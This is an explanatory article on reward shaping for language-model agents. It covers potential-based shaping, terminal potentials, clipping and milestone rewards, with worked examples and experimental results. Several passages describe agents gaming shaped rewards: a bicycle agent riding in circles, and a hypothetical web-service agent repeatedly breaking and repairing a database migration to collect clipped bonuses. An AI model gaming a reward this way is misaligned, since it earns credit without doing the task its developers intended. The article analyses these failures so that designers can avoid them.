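# Potential functions and reward machines for agent tasks with milestones

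## Agents, rewards and milestones

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output as text before writing the next command. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with numbers called rewards, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. On short tasks, one point for success and none for failure can be enough. On long tasks, nearly all early attempts fail, but some get much further than others. A program can often measure this progress by counting the tests that pass or the records that have changed. It is harder to turn that measurement into reward without rewarding the wrong behaviour. Reinforcement learning has two older methods for doing this. A potential function gives reward for changes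 in a progress score, and a reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of which milestones have happened.

### What happens in an episode

Suppose an operator asks an agent to restore a web service that has stopped responding. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and it begins with a prompt that describes the task. The agent writes a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the configuration file, and the environment returns an observation, in this case the file's contents. Both go at the end of the transcript, which holds everything the agent has read and written so far, and the agent uses the updated transcript to choose its next command. One tool call and its observation make up a step.

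Episodes end in several ways. The environment may signal success, as a text game does when the player wins. The agent may decide that it has finished. In the software-repair episodes of *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), the agent searches a code repository, reads the relevant files, writes a patch and then issues the command "submit". The agent may also reach a turn limit, possibly after making substantial progress. This limit can greatly affect the score. When Wang and Ammanabrolu raised it from 10 tool calls to 40 and lengthened the context to match, the trained agent's score on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks, rose from 3% to 22%.

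The transcript differs from the environment state, which is the actual condition of the files, databases and services. The agent never sees the whole environment state. It sees only what its commands printed, and on long tasks perhaps only part of that, because the model can read only a bounded window of its own history, as *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out. This situation is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process.

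### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning a state is a description of the situation so complete that knowing the past as well would not improve a prediction of what comes next. Theorists call this the Markov property. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation; for a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, reading the transcript and producing a command. After step t the agent receives a reward rₜ, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

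r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A reward is Markov if a program could compute it from only the current state, the action and the next state. "One point if the service answers now" is Markov with respect to the environment state. "One point for migrating the database, provided the agent tested the migration on a copy first" is non-Markovian unless the test left some trace on disk.

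With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 37% of its value. Language-agent training usually sets γ to 1, which discounts nothing, so a success after forty steps earns exactly as much as one after ten. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task can run forever, which is unnecessary for text generation because it always stops. *EPO* (2025) also uses γ = 1 for agents in household and science text games, with a reward of zero on every turn but the last. In a text game, Wang and Ammanabrolu got 66% success with γ = 0.99 and 78% with γ = 1, with the other settings unchanged. This is only limited support for setting γ to 1, because they tested one small model on one kind of game. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement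 Learning for LLMs*, instead formally define the agent's objective with γ strictly below 1.

### From rewards to a better policy

Policy-gradient training raises or lowers the probability of each action the agent took, in proportion to some weight, and much of the difference between methods lies in how they compute the weight. The crudest weight is the whole return. Say an attempt of five actions earned rewards of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Its return (with γ = 1) is 2, but the third action had no hand in the point that the second one earned, so a better weight for it is the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onward, which is 1. Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the average update as it was and changes only its noise. Even so, a reward-to-go of 1 means little by itself. If attempts usually collect 1.5 from that position on, the third action did worse than usual, and subtracting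 this typical value, the baseline, gives it an advantage of −0.5. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the critic, typically a model about as large as the agent's own, and compares several attempts at the same prompt. Attempt i, with total reward Rᵢ, has the advantage

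Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, then μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

In this basic form, GRPO gives every token the agent wrote during an attempt the same advantage, which depends on the total reward and not on when the rewards arrived. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step. In that version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it, so timing matters. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of the baseline, which GRPO takes from the start of the task and uses throughout. If an agent nearly restores the service and then wrecks it with its last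 command, GRPO still compares the result with the average for whole attempts, even though the agent was in a very different position before that command than when it had just read the prompt.

### Why paying only for success fails on long tasks

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting each part of a 50-part task right, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. If training compares attempts in groups of eight, about 96% of groups contain no success. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, whether it got three parts right or 49. Each reward therefore equals the group mean, the GRPO formula gives zero divided by zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero or skip the group. The group uses computer time without changing the model.

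*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on how this affects the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient, roughly the size of its useful part relative to its random part. Suppose a task has n intermediate results, and the agent reaches each with probability p once the prerequisites are in place. If only complete success is rewarded, the ratio shrinks like p^(n/2), so doubling n squares an already small factor. If the reward at the end is the fraction of results reached, the ratio shrinks only like 1/√n. With rewards at each turn, it falls no faster than 1/log n under some regularity conditions. In one simulated task, Fu and colleagues needed more than 12 million samples to see a single success.

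They also trained a small language model on synthetic mathematics problems whose length they could set. At length 8, success-only GRPO took the model from 13% correct to 68%. At length 16 it managed only 8%, from a start of about 6%. Rewarding segments of the attempt for the intermediate results they reached gave 65% at length 8 and 42% at length 16. So partial credit bought nothing on the shorter problems and a factor of five on the longer ones. (Another language model judged which results an attempt had reached, so its mistakes are part of those figures.)

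Agents with real tools show the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. On SWE-Gym, Wang and Ammanabrolu compared a reward of one point for passing the full test suite with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The agent's score rose from 4% to 4.2% with the first reward and to 22% with the second. But they evaluated on only 25 tasks, and they report their SWE-Gym results as test-suite passing ratios, which may be close to what the second reward measures. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) replaced a milestone reward with one given only for correct format and a gold-level result. The share of competitions in which a 30-billion-parameter agent won any medal fell from 27.3% to 13.6%, and the agent no longer always produced a valid submission file. Those percentages fit a test set of 22 competitions, which would mean that the agent won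 medals in six competitions with the milestone reward and in three without it. With the same change, a 14-billion-parameter agent seems to have won just one fewer medal.

Rare rewards can also lead to even rarer ones, because they give uninformative updates that leave the agent producing poor attempts. Shen and colleagues call this loop the sparse-reward closure.

More frequent reward is not necessarily better. In a text game, Wang and Ammanabrolu found that PPO reached 41% success with reward only at the end and 58% with reward at nearly every step. With reward about every three steps, it reached 29%, no better than the untrained model. Frequency alone can hardly explain that dip, and they warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can mislead the agent. Model size seems to matter too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared dense, semi-sparse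 and success-only rewards, and a schedule that moves from dense to sparse, on a travel-planning benchmark with the data and base models fixed. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), smaller models gained from staged rewards, while larger ones converged faster with simple dense rewards.

### What a program can measure along the way

Zhang and colleagues define an agent's reward as a task reward on completion, a sub-reward for progress at a step, and zero otherwise. They leave the sub-reward almost entirely unspecified, and a developer can base it on three raw signals.

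- A milestone count is the number of intermediate conditions or events that the agent has reached, such as stages of a quest in a text game.
- A test-pass fraction is the share of a test suite that passes at a given moment.
- A state check is a program that reads the environment state and reports whether a milestone holds. The reward for a valid submission file in the machine-learning sandbox comes close to one.

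The signals overlap, since several state checks add up to a count and a fraction is a count divided by a total. But they can behave differently over time, because a count of milestones ever reached never falls, while a state check that has passed can later fail.

All three depend on a program inspecting something real, and some evidence suggests that this is worthwhile. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an agent using tests written by language models instead of the real SWE-Gym tests, it scored 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on the model, compared with 22% using the real tests.

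### The web service

For the agent that has to restore the web service, the developer has written four state checks: the configuration is valid, the database has been migrated to its new structure, the tests pass, and the health page (a web address that reports whether the service is running) responds. The task counts as a success when all four hold. In one attempt, the agent does the following.

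| Step | What the agent does | Checks that hold afterwards | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | None | 0 |
| 1 | Corrects the configuration | Configuration | 1 |
| 2 | Migrates the database | Configuration, database | 2 |
| 3 | Changes a table by hand and breaks the migration | Configuration | 1 |
| 4 | Repairs the migration | Configuration, database | 2 |
| 5 | Fixes the code that the tests exercise | Configuration, database, tests | 3 |

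There the episode ends, without success, because the health page still does not answer.

A success-only reward gives this attempt zero, the same as an agent that never opened the configuration file. If the developer instead gives one point whenever a check goes from failing to passing, the attempt gets 4, because the migration check is counted twice. An agent that reached the same final condition without breaking anything would get 3, and one that repeatedly broke and repaired the migration would get more than either. Rewarding the number of passing checks after every step gives 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 9, plus another 3 for each further step in which the agent does nothing. To design a sounder scheme, the developer has to decide whether the agent should lose points at step 3 and regain them at step 4, and how much credit it should keep when the episode stops with three of the four checks passing.

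## Rewarding the change in a progress score

An agent that breaks its own migration and then repairs it should not earn more reward than one that never broke it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

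Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes this account and reduces it to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can always increase its total reward by making another round trip before finishing, so it never has a reason to reach the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this. A step back then gives −4, and the round trip totals −2, as it did under the original rewards.

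Other bonuses can go wrong in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win.

### Potential functions

The remedy for the bicycle amounts to giving the four positions heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewarding every change in height. In general, a potential function Φ assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task's own reward R plus a shaping reward F:

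F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This F is the potential difference. With γ at 1 it is simply the change in Φ.

For the web service, Φ can be the number of state checks that pass. The training program runs the four checks after each command and compares the new count with the old one. Here is the earlier attempt again, scored with one point for each rise in the count and with potential differences for two values of γ.

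| Step | Φ afterwards | One point per rise | Potential difference, γ = 1 | Potential difference, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrects the configuration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2. Migrates the database | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3. Breaks the migration | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.01 |
| 4. Repairs the migration | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 5. Fixes the code | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Return | | 4 | 3 | 2.85 (discounted) |

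With potential differences and γ = 1, the agent loses a point at step 3 and regains it at step 4. Its total is 3, the same as an agent would get for reaching that final condition without the accident. Each further cycle of breaking and repairing would add 1 to the return in the third column and 0 to the return in the fourth.

### Why the intermediate potentials cancel

Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With γ at 1, the shaping rewards add up to

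[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, and what remains is

Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

This cancellation is called telescoping. The sum of the changes depends only on the progress scores at the start and end, whatever route the agent takes and however often it loses progress along the way.

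With γ below 1, the return multiplies the reward of step t by γᵗ. The contribution of that step is therefore

γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)

The right-hand side is again a plain change, this time in the discounted potential γᵗΦ(sₜ). So the sum telescopes as before, to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the example this is 0.99⁵ × 3 − 0, or about 2.85, which matches the sum of the last column. The γ in front of Φ(s′) gives the potential the agent gains on entering a state the same discount as the potential it gives up on leaving that state, so the two cancel.

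*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy a hiker needs to work against gravity depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk. Similarly, the total shaping reward along a path depends only on its start and end states and, with discounting, on its length.

### What the theorem guarantees

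The agent has no influence over Φ(s₀), because the episode starts there. If the end term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes, shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best. The end term does vanish when γ is below 1, Φ is bounded and the episode never stops, or when the designer counts Φ as zero wherever an episode stops. (The table keeps Φ at 3 when the agent stops, which is why 3 points are left over.)

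Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this property, policy invariance, for potential differences in general. Klassen sets out the proof, which looks at one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return that an agent can still get after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state:

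Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This has the same form as the first equation, with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. The Q of the shaped task is therefore the original Q minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it does not change how the actions rank. The identity also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a policy that falls slightly short of optimal on the shaped task falls short by the same amount on the original task.

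The theorem allows any Φ, so an uninformative one is as safe as a good one. Ideally Φ(s) would be the best return still available from s. The shaped values would then all be zero, and the agent could find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. Designers do not know that return in advance, so they approximate it. In one experiment from the 1999 paper, which Klassen summarises, an agent on a grid has to visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal. The potential is −(5 − k − 0.5)t/5, where k is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to go straight to the goal. With t fixed, each flag raises the potential by t/5, so the potential amounts to a milestone count. The state includes a record of the flags collected so far, without which Φ could not be a function of the state.

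### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any shaping reward that is not a potential difference, there is at least one environment, with some transition probabilities and some task reward, in which a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is not optimal for the task. Such a bonus may be harmless in some environments, but a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule out that it will mislead the agent.

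*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with several players, using a counterexample modelled on the original one. Reduced to one player, the counterexample has three states. From A the agent can go straight to C, or it can go to B and then to C, where nothing more happens. Suppose that the discounted bonus on the route through B exceeds the bonus on the direct route by Δ. This cannot happen if the bonus is a difference of potentials and Φ(C) is zero. If the task itself gives Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without the bonus, but the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. Whenever a bonus gives different totals for two routes to the same state, there is a task in which it changes which route is better.

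The 1999 proof allows every state to follow every other, but designers usually know that some transitions are impossible. Someone building a grid world may not know where the walls are but can be certain that the agent will not teleport. Jenner and colleagues show that, for endless discounted tasks, bounded potentials are still the only safe additive bonus under this kind of partial knowledge. This result requires that whenever two different states might come next, two different actions could lead to them.

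*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies of a single, fully known environment, a wider class than potential shaping. But checking whether a change belongs to this class requires knowing which actions are optimal in each state, and a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. A developer who writes one scoring rule for thousands of code repositories is much closer to the situation the 1999 theorem assumes, in which the environment is unknown.

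### Dropping the negative part

A developer may dislike the −1 at step 3, perhaps because punishing an agent that is still exploring seems harsh, and may give it only the gains:

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

For the web service, this clipped difference is the scheme that gives one point per rise. Clipping removes the guarantee. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that, with clipping, every cycle of states on which Φ varies has a positive reward. A cycle ends where it began, so the changes in Φ along it add up to zero, and the rises must equal the falls in total size. The clipped bonus counts only the rises, so one trip around the cycle earns half the sum of the absolute changes, which is positive because Φ varies.

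An agent can earn much more by repeatedly breaking and repairing its work than by completing the task. Suppose the web-service agent has 40 tool calls and γ is 1. It could correct the configuration and migrate the database in two calls, then use the other 38 to break and repair the migration 19 times, for a return of 2 + 19 = 21. An agent that got all four checks to pass without doing this would earn 4, plus perhaps 1 for success.

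Discounting limits the reward an agent can collect by repeating a cycle, but doesn't eliminate it. If a cycle takes L steps, repeating it forever earns at most the reward of one cycle divided by 1 − γᴸ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate this for a small grid on which the agent goes back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each cycle takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around, and earns about 0.118. With γ at 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal.

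### Using the wrong discount

A less visible mistake is to reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the return discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99, and Φ rises by 1 and falls back ten steps later. The gain counts as 1 but the loss counts as only 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the agent keeps about 0.096 for progress it no longer has. To collect that 0.096, it would give up any smaller amount of task reward, discounted to the same moment.

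The correct potential difference removes this extra reward by applying a small penalty on each step that the agent keeps its progress. The agent gets 0.99 for the gain, loses 0.01 on each of the next nine steps, and loses 1 when the progress disappears. After discounting, these amounts sum to exactly zero.

This mistake is milder than clipping. The sum of discounted plain differences equals a weighted average of the potentials after each step, with earlier steps weighted more, minus the starting potential. The average cannot exceed the highest potential, so the agent cannot collect unlimited reward from a loop. But it has a reason to raise the score early, even if the gain will not last.

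The mismatch can also run the other way. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states the general requirement, which is that the γ in the shaping reward must be the one that the agent's own update uses. Language-agent training usually sets that γ to 1, so a developer who copies 0.99 from older code breaks the rule. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the potential difference in a way that makes the effect plain:

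γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is progress, and the last part is a term that the agent receives at every step, even when it makes no progress. Nothing cancels this term in an undiscounted return, so the five rewards in the last column of the table add up to 2.91 instead of 3, and 30 further idle steps with three checks passing would subtract another 0.9, nearly the reward for a whole milestone. If Φ is negative, as it is when a designer uses minus the distance to a goal, the per-step penalty becomes a bonus, which is largest far from the goal.

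### Twenty runs in which no agent learned

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested clipping by experiment, changing only the reward between conditions. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In each, the agent has 324 steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through the only opening in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a task reward of zero. The agent has no memory and sees only a small window of cells around it. They trained it using PPO with γ = 0.99 for 3 million steps per run, with ten runs per condition and 160 runs in total, and preregistered the main comparisons.

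They used two potentials, the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal and the negative of the length of the shortest open path, each scaled to −1 at the start. The clipped bonus used the straight-line distance. The results below are for a window of 7 × 7 cells, and "success" is the average success rate over all of training.

| Reward during training | Wall: success | Wall: runs that never learned | Lava: success | Lava: runs that never learned |
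|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | 0.56 | 1 of 10 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0 of 10 | 0.45 | 3 of 10 |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0 of 10 | 0.84 | 0 of 10 |
| With clipped straight-line bonus | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 |

So the clipped bonus turned a task that every agent could learn unaided into one that none learned. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar had the trained agents always take their most probable action, the agents returned to an earlier state in at least 99.7% of episodes. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of bonus, against 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the proper straight-line potential. (Those smaller totals are undiscounted, so the per-step term shows up in them.)

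This is good evidence about clipping, because the two straight-line conditions contain the same distance information. However, it comes from two tiny tasks and one PPO configuration, and an agent without memory is probably more prone to going in circles than one that can read its own transcript. A better memory still would not remove the incentive to circle, because that incentive comes from the reward.

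The same experiments show that the theorem does not guarantee faster learning. The straight-line potential did not speed up learning on either task. The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task. Unaided agents mostly failed that task because they could not find the opening, and this potential leads agents straight through it. Its advantage over the task reward alone was only just significant with the 7 × 7 window (p = 0.0499) but clearer with a 5 × 5 window, where average success rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

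Early training could also become more dangerous. During the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava with the task reward alone, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Because Φ is negative on the grid and zero once an episode ends, a step into lava immediately gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the path, this reward is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal give the same shaping reward, so entering lava is never optimal, but a nearly random agent has yet to learn this.

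The oddest failure was on the wall task with the smaller window. All ten agents learned with the task reward alone, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did, and they went in loops until time ran out. The per-step term could have been the cause, because in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 points in total before discounting, while one that reached the goal collected only 2.11 to 2.14. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, so that standing still lowered the total reward instead of raising it. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the per-step term cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that PPO's critic may have trouble estimating values that depend on the agent's position on a map it cannot see, or that the rescaling of rewards during training may be the cause,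 but they tested neither idea.

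## What happens to the score when the episode ends

With γ at 1, shaping adds Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the return. Φ(first state) is the same for every attempt at a task, but Φ(last state), called the terminal potential, depends on where the agent's commands end the episode. A developer can set the terminal potential to zero or keep the measured score. That choice determines whether shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged and whether a failed attempt earns anything for its progress.

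### Two endings with different potentials

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a terminal potential can mislead an agent. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can move to g₁ or g₂, and either move ends the episode. Entering g₁ earns a task reward of 0, and entering g₂ earns 100, so the agent should choose g₂. But the designer has given g₁ a potential of 1000 and g₂ a potential of only 10. With shaping, the two moves earn:

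- g₁: 0 + 1000γ
- g₂: 100 + 10γ

The agent does better at g₁ when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101, because 990γ then exceeds 100. When γ is 1, it gets 1000 for the wrong ending and 110 for the right one.

This does not contradict the 1999 theorem. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original proof covers only tasks that run forever or end in a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. With γ below 1, an agent that had to stay in g₁ forever would receive a shaping reward of 1000γ − 1000 on every further step. After discounting, these losses would add up to exactly −1000γ and cancel what the agent gained on entering, but it avoids them because the episode ends.

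In earlier work, Grześ suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem back by one step, because the remaining rewards telescope to the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's actions. The 2017 solution sets Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The final shaping reward is then minus the potential of the previous state, which cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. The state where one episode ends keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain intuitively that shaping normally cancels each potential on the next step, but the last potential of an episode has no next step to cancel it.

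The terminal potential can also be a constant other than zero. For undiscounted tasks, Grześ shows that any constant works if it is the same for every ending, because each episode ends once and the constant is added once. With γ below 1, a positive constant would add more to the return of an agent that finished sooner. Forbes and colleagues give a more general sufficient condition, which is that at each step the expected difference between the discounted terminal potential and the current potential does not depend on the action the agent takes next. Setting the terminal potential to zero satisfies this for any ordinary potential on states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a neural network learns the potential, training does not ensure a zero at the end, so the developer has to impose it.

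### Turn limits

Grześ's rule also applies when an episode stops because time has run out. If the web-service agent is limited to 40 tool calls and three checks pass after the last one, Φ must still count as zero in that final state, because the agent's earlier commands determined the state in which the episode stopped.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a different rule in their grid worlds. They set Φ to zero at the goal and in lava but kept its measured value when the agent ran out of time. This hardly mattered with γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, because 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04 and the leftover term could be at most 4% of the largest potential. The leftover term matters more in language-agent training. After 40 calls, a γ of 0.99 would still leave 67% of the terminal potential in the return, and the usual γ of 1 leaves all of it.

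Keeping the measured value makes sense in some algorithms. If a time limit exists only to save computing time, the agent could have gone on earning reward. An algorithm with a critic can account for this by adding the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, which is called bootstrapping. On the shaped task, the correct estimate is the original value of the state minus Φ. This −Φ cancels the retained Φ, so the return is again free of the potential. GRPO has no critic, so a developer who wants policy invariance has to zero the potential at the turn limit too.

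### What zeroing does to partial credit

In the web-service attempt that ended with three checks passing, the shaping rewards were 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1. If the terminal potential is set to zero, the last reward becomes −2, because Φ falls from 2 to 0 when the agent fixes the code and the episode ends. The total is then 0. The table compares this attempt with three others, for γ = 1 and one point for success.

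| How the attempt ends | Checks passing | Return, zeroed terminal potential | Return, retained terminal potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives up at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The turn limit stops it after the migration | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| It stops before the health page answers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| It succeeds | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Every failed attempt from the same start has the same return, however far it got. This follows from the guarantee, because shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant and policies that always fail have the same task reward. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the theorem for language agents with a fixed number of steps, although its experiments use no shaping and reward only the quality of the final result. Shaping changes when the rewards arrive, which matters only to training methods that use their timing.

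Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also make the total reward negative on the step that succeeds. If the web-service agent has three checks passing and then gets the health page to respond, it receives 1 for success and −3 from shaping, for a total of −2. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw a similar effect when they added 1 to their potential. The step into the goal then had a shaping reward of almost −1, which nearly cancelled the reward for reaching it. After 500,000 steps, five of ten agents still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three of ten before the change. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but ten runs are too few to draw a strong conclusion from it.

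### Keeping the credit on purpose

Some researchers prefer to give up the guarantee. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find a goal on a map with eight rooms. They computed the potential by solving a simplified map in which each region was a single state. Changing only whether the terminal potential was zeroed or retained made a noticeable difference to learning. Early in training, only retaining it gave failed episodes different returns depending on how near the goal they seemed to have ended.

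Cipollone and colleagues ran two learners on the same experience to recover the original optimum. One learned from the shaped reward and chose the actions, while the other learned from the task reward alone and supplied the final policy. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another. GRPO improves the policy that made the attempts, so it can't use this method, and a developer who keeps the terminal potential in GRPO has to accept a changed objective.

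Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, do accept it. They train language agents on 1,170 long tasks, such as rebuilding a retail data warehouse from six months of messy files. A program knows the correct intermediate states of each task and scores the agent's files after every turn, which gives a Φ between 0 and 1. An attempt earns

(1 if it passes) + 0.25 × Φ(last state)

An attempt passes only if the agent submits its work and a strict verifier accepts it. If the agent runs out of turns or tokens first, it still gets the second part of the reward, which is based on progress. In one group of eight attempts at the warehouse task, two agents submitted incomplete warehouses, five ran out of tokens before finishing, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. A success-only reward would give all eight zero, but this one ranks them by progress and gives the unsubmitted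 complete warehouse the full 0.25.

A passing attempt always scores 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no failure can outscore a success. The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of computing and mathematics tasks within five tries, 65% more than its base model. That improvement came from the new training tasks and the reward together.

### Progressive point matching

Fu and colleagues also keep the terminal potential, but they design it so that, under one assumption, the best policy stays the same. Their method, progressive point matching, starts from a reference solution to each problem. A language model breaks the solution into n reasoning points, such as "the total number of schools is x + 8", the last of which is the final answer. The progress score φ is the number of these points that an attempt has reached so far, and each segment of the attempt earns the increase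 in φ:

reward for a segment = φ(after the segment) − φ(before it)

An attempt starts with no points and keeps every point it reaches, so its rewards add up to φ(last state), the number of points reached by the end.

On its own, this score has the same flaw as Grześ's example. Suppose the reference solution has nine points. An attempt that follows it through eight points and then gets stuck scores 8, while an attempt that finds the answer by a different route and matches only two points and the answer scores 3.

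Fu and colleagues fix this with a rule they call shortcutting. They arrange the points in a graph of prerequisites and count a point as reached once the attempt has reached all the points that depend on it. Every point in the graph leads to the answer, so reaching the answer counts as reaching every point, and the unconventional success now scores 9.

By their Proposition 4.1, progressive point matching and success-only reward have exactly the same optimal policies if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The return under progressive point matching is φ(last state), which lies between 0 and n and equals n only when the attempt reaches the goal. The highest possible expected return is therefore n, and a policy attains it only by reaching the goal with probability 1. The same policies maximize success-only reward. So the potential at the end of an episode can stay in the return without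 changing which policies are optimal, provided that success has the highest potential and some policy can be sure of success.

### Why the signal lasts longer

Fu and colleagues' theorem on the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is simple to explain when only success is rewarded. A reward of 1 received with small probability q has a mean of q and a standard deviation of about √q, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about √q. Success requires all n points, each with probability p, so q is pⁿ and the ratio is about p^(n/2).

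If the agent works on one point per turn and each turn earns the reward for its own point, the ratio instead grows or shrinks with

E[C] / √Var(C)

where C is the number of points the agent reaches. The result depends on how the points are connected:

- If the n points are independent of each other, C has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The ratio grows like √n, so longer tasks give a cleaner signal.
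- If every point depends on the one before it, the agent makes no more progress after its first failure. The expected number of points stays below p/(1 − p) however long the chain is, and the ratio levels off at a constant.
- If many points become available together after a long chain of prerequisites, progress is again close to all-or-nothing. In the worst case, the ratio shrinks like 1/√n.

Fu and colleagues tested the first two structures with a series of separate arithmetic puzzles and a sequence of operations on one matrix. In both, rewarding each turn worked better than rewarding only success. The gap grew with length, but more slowly for the matrix, as the theorem predicts.

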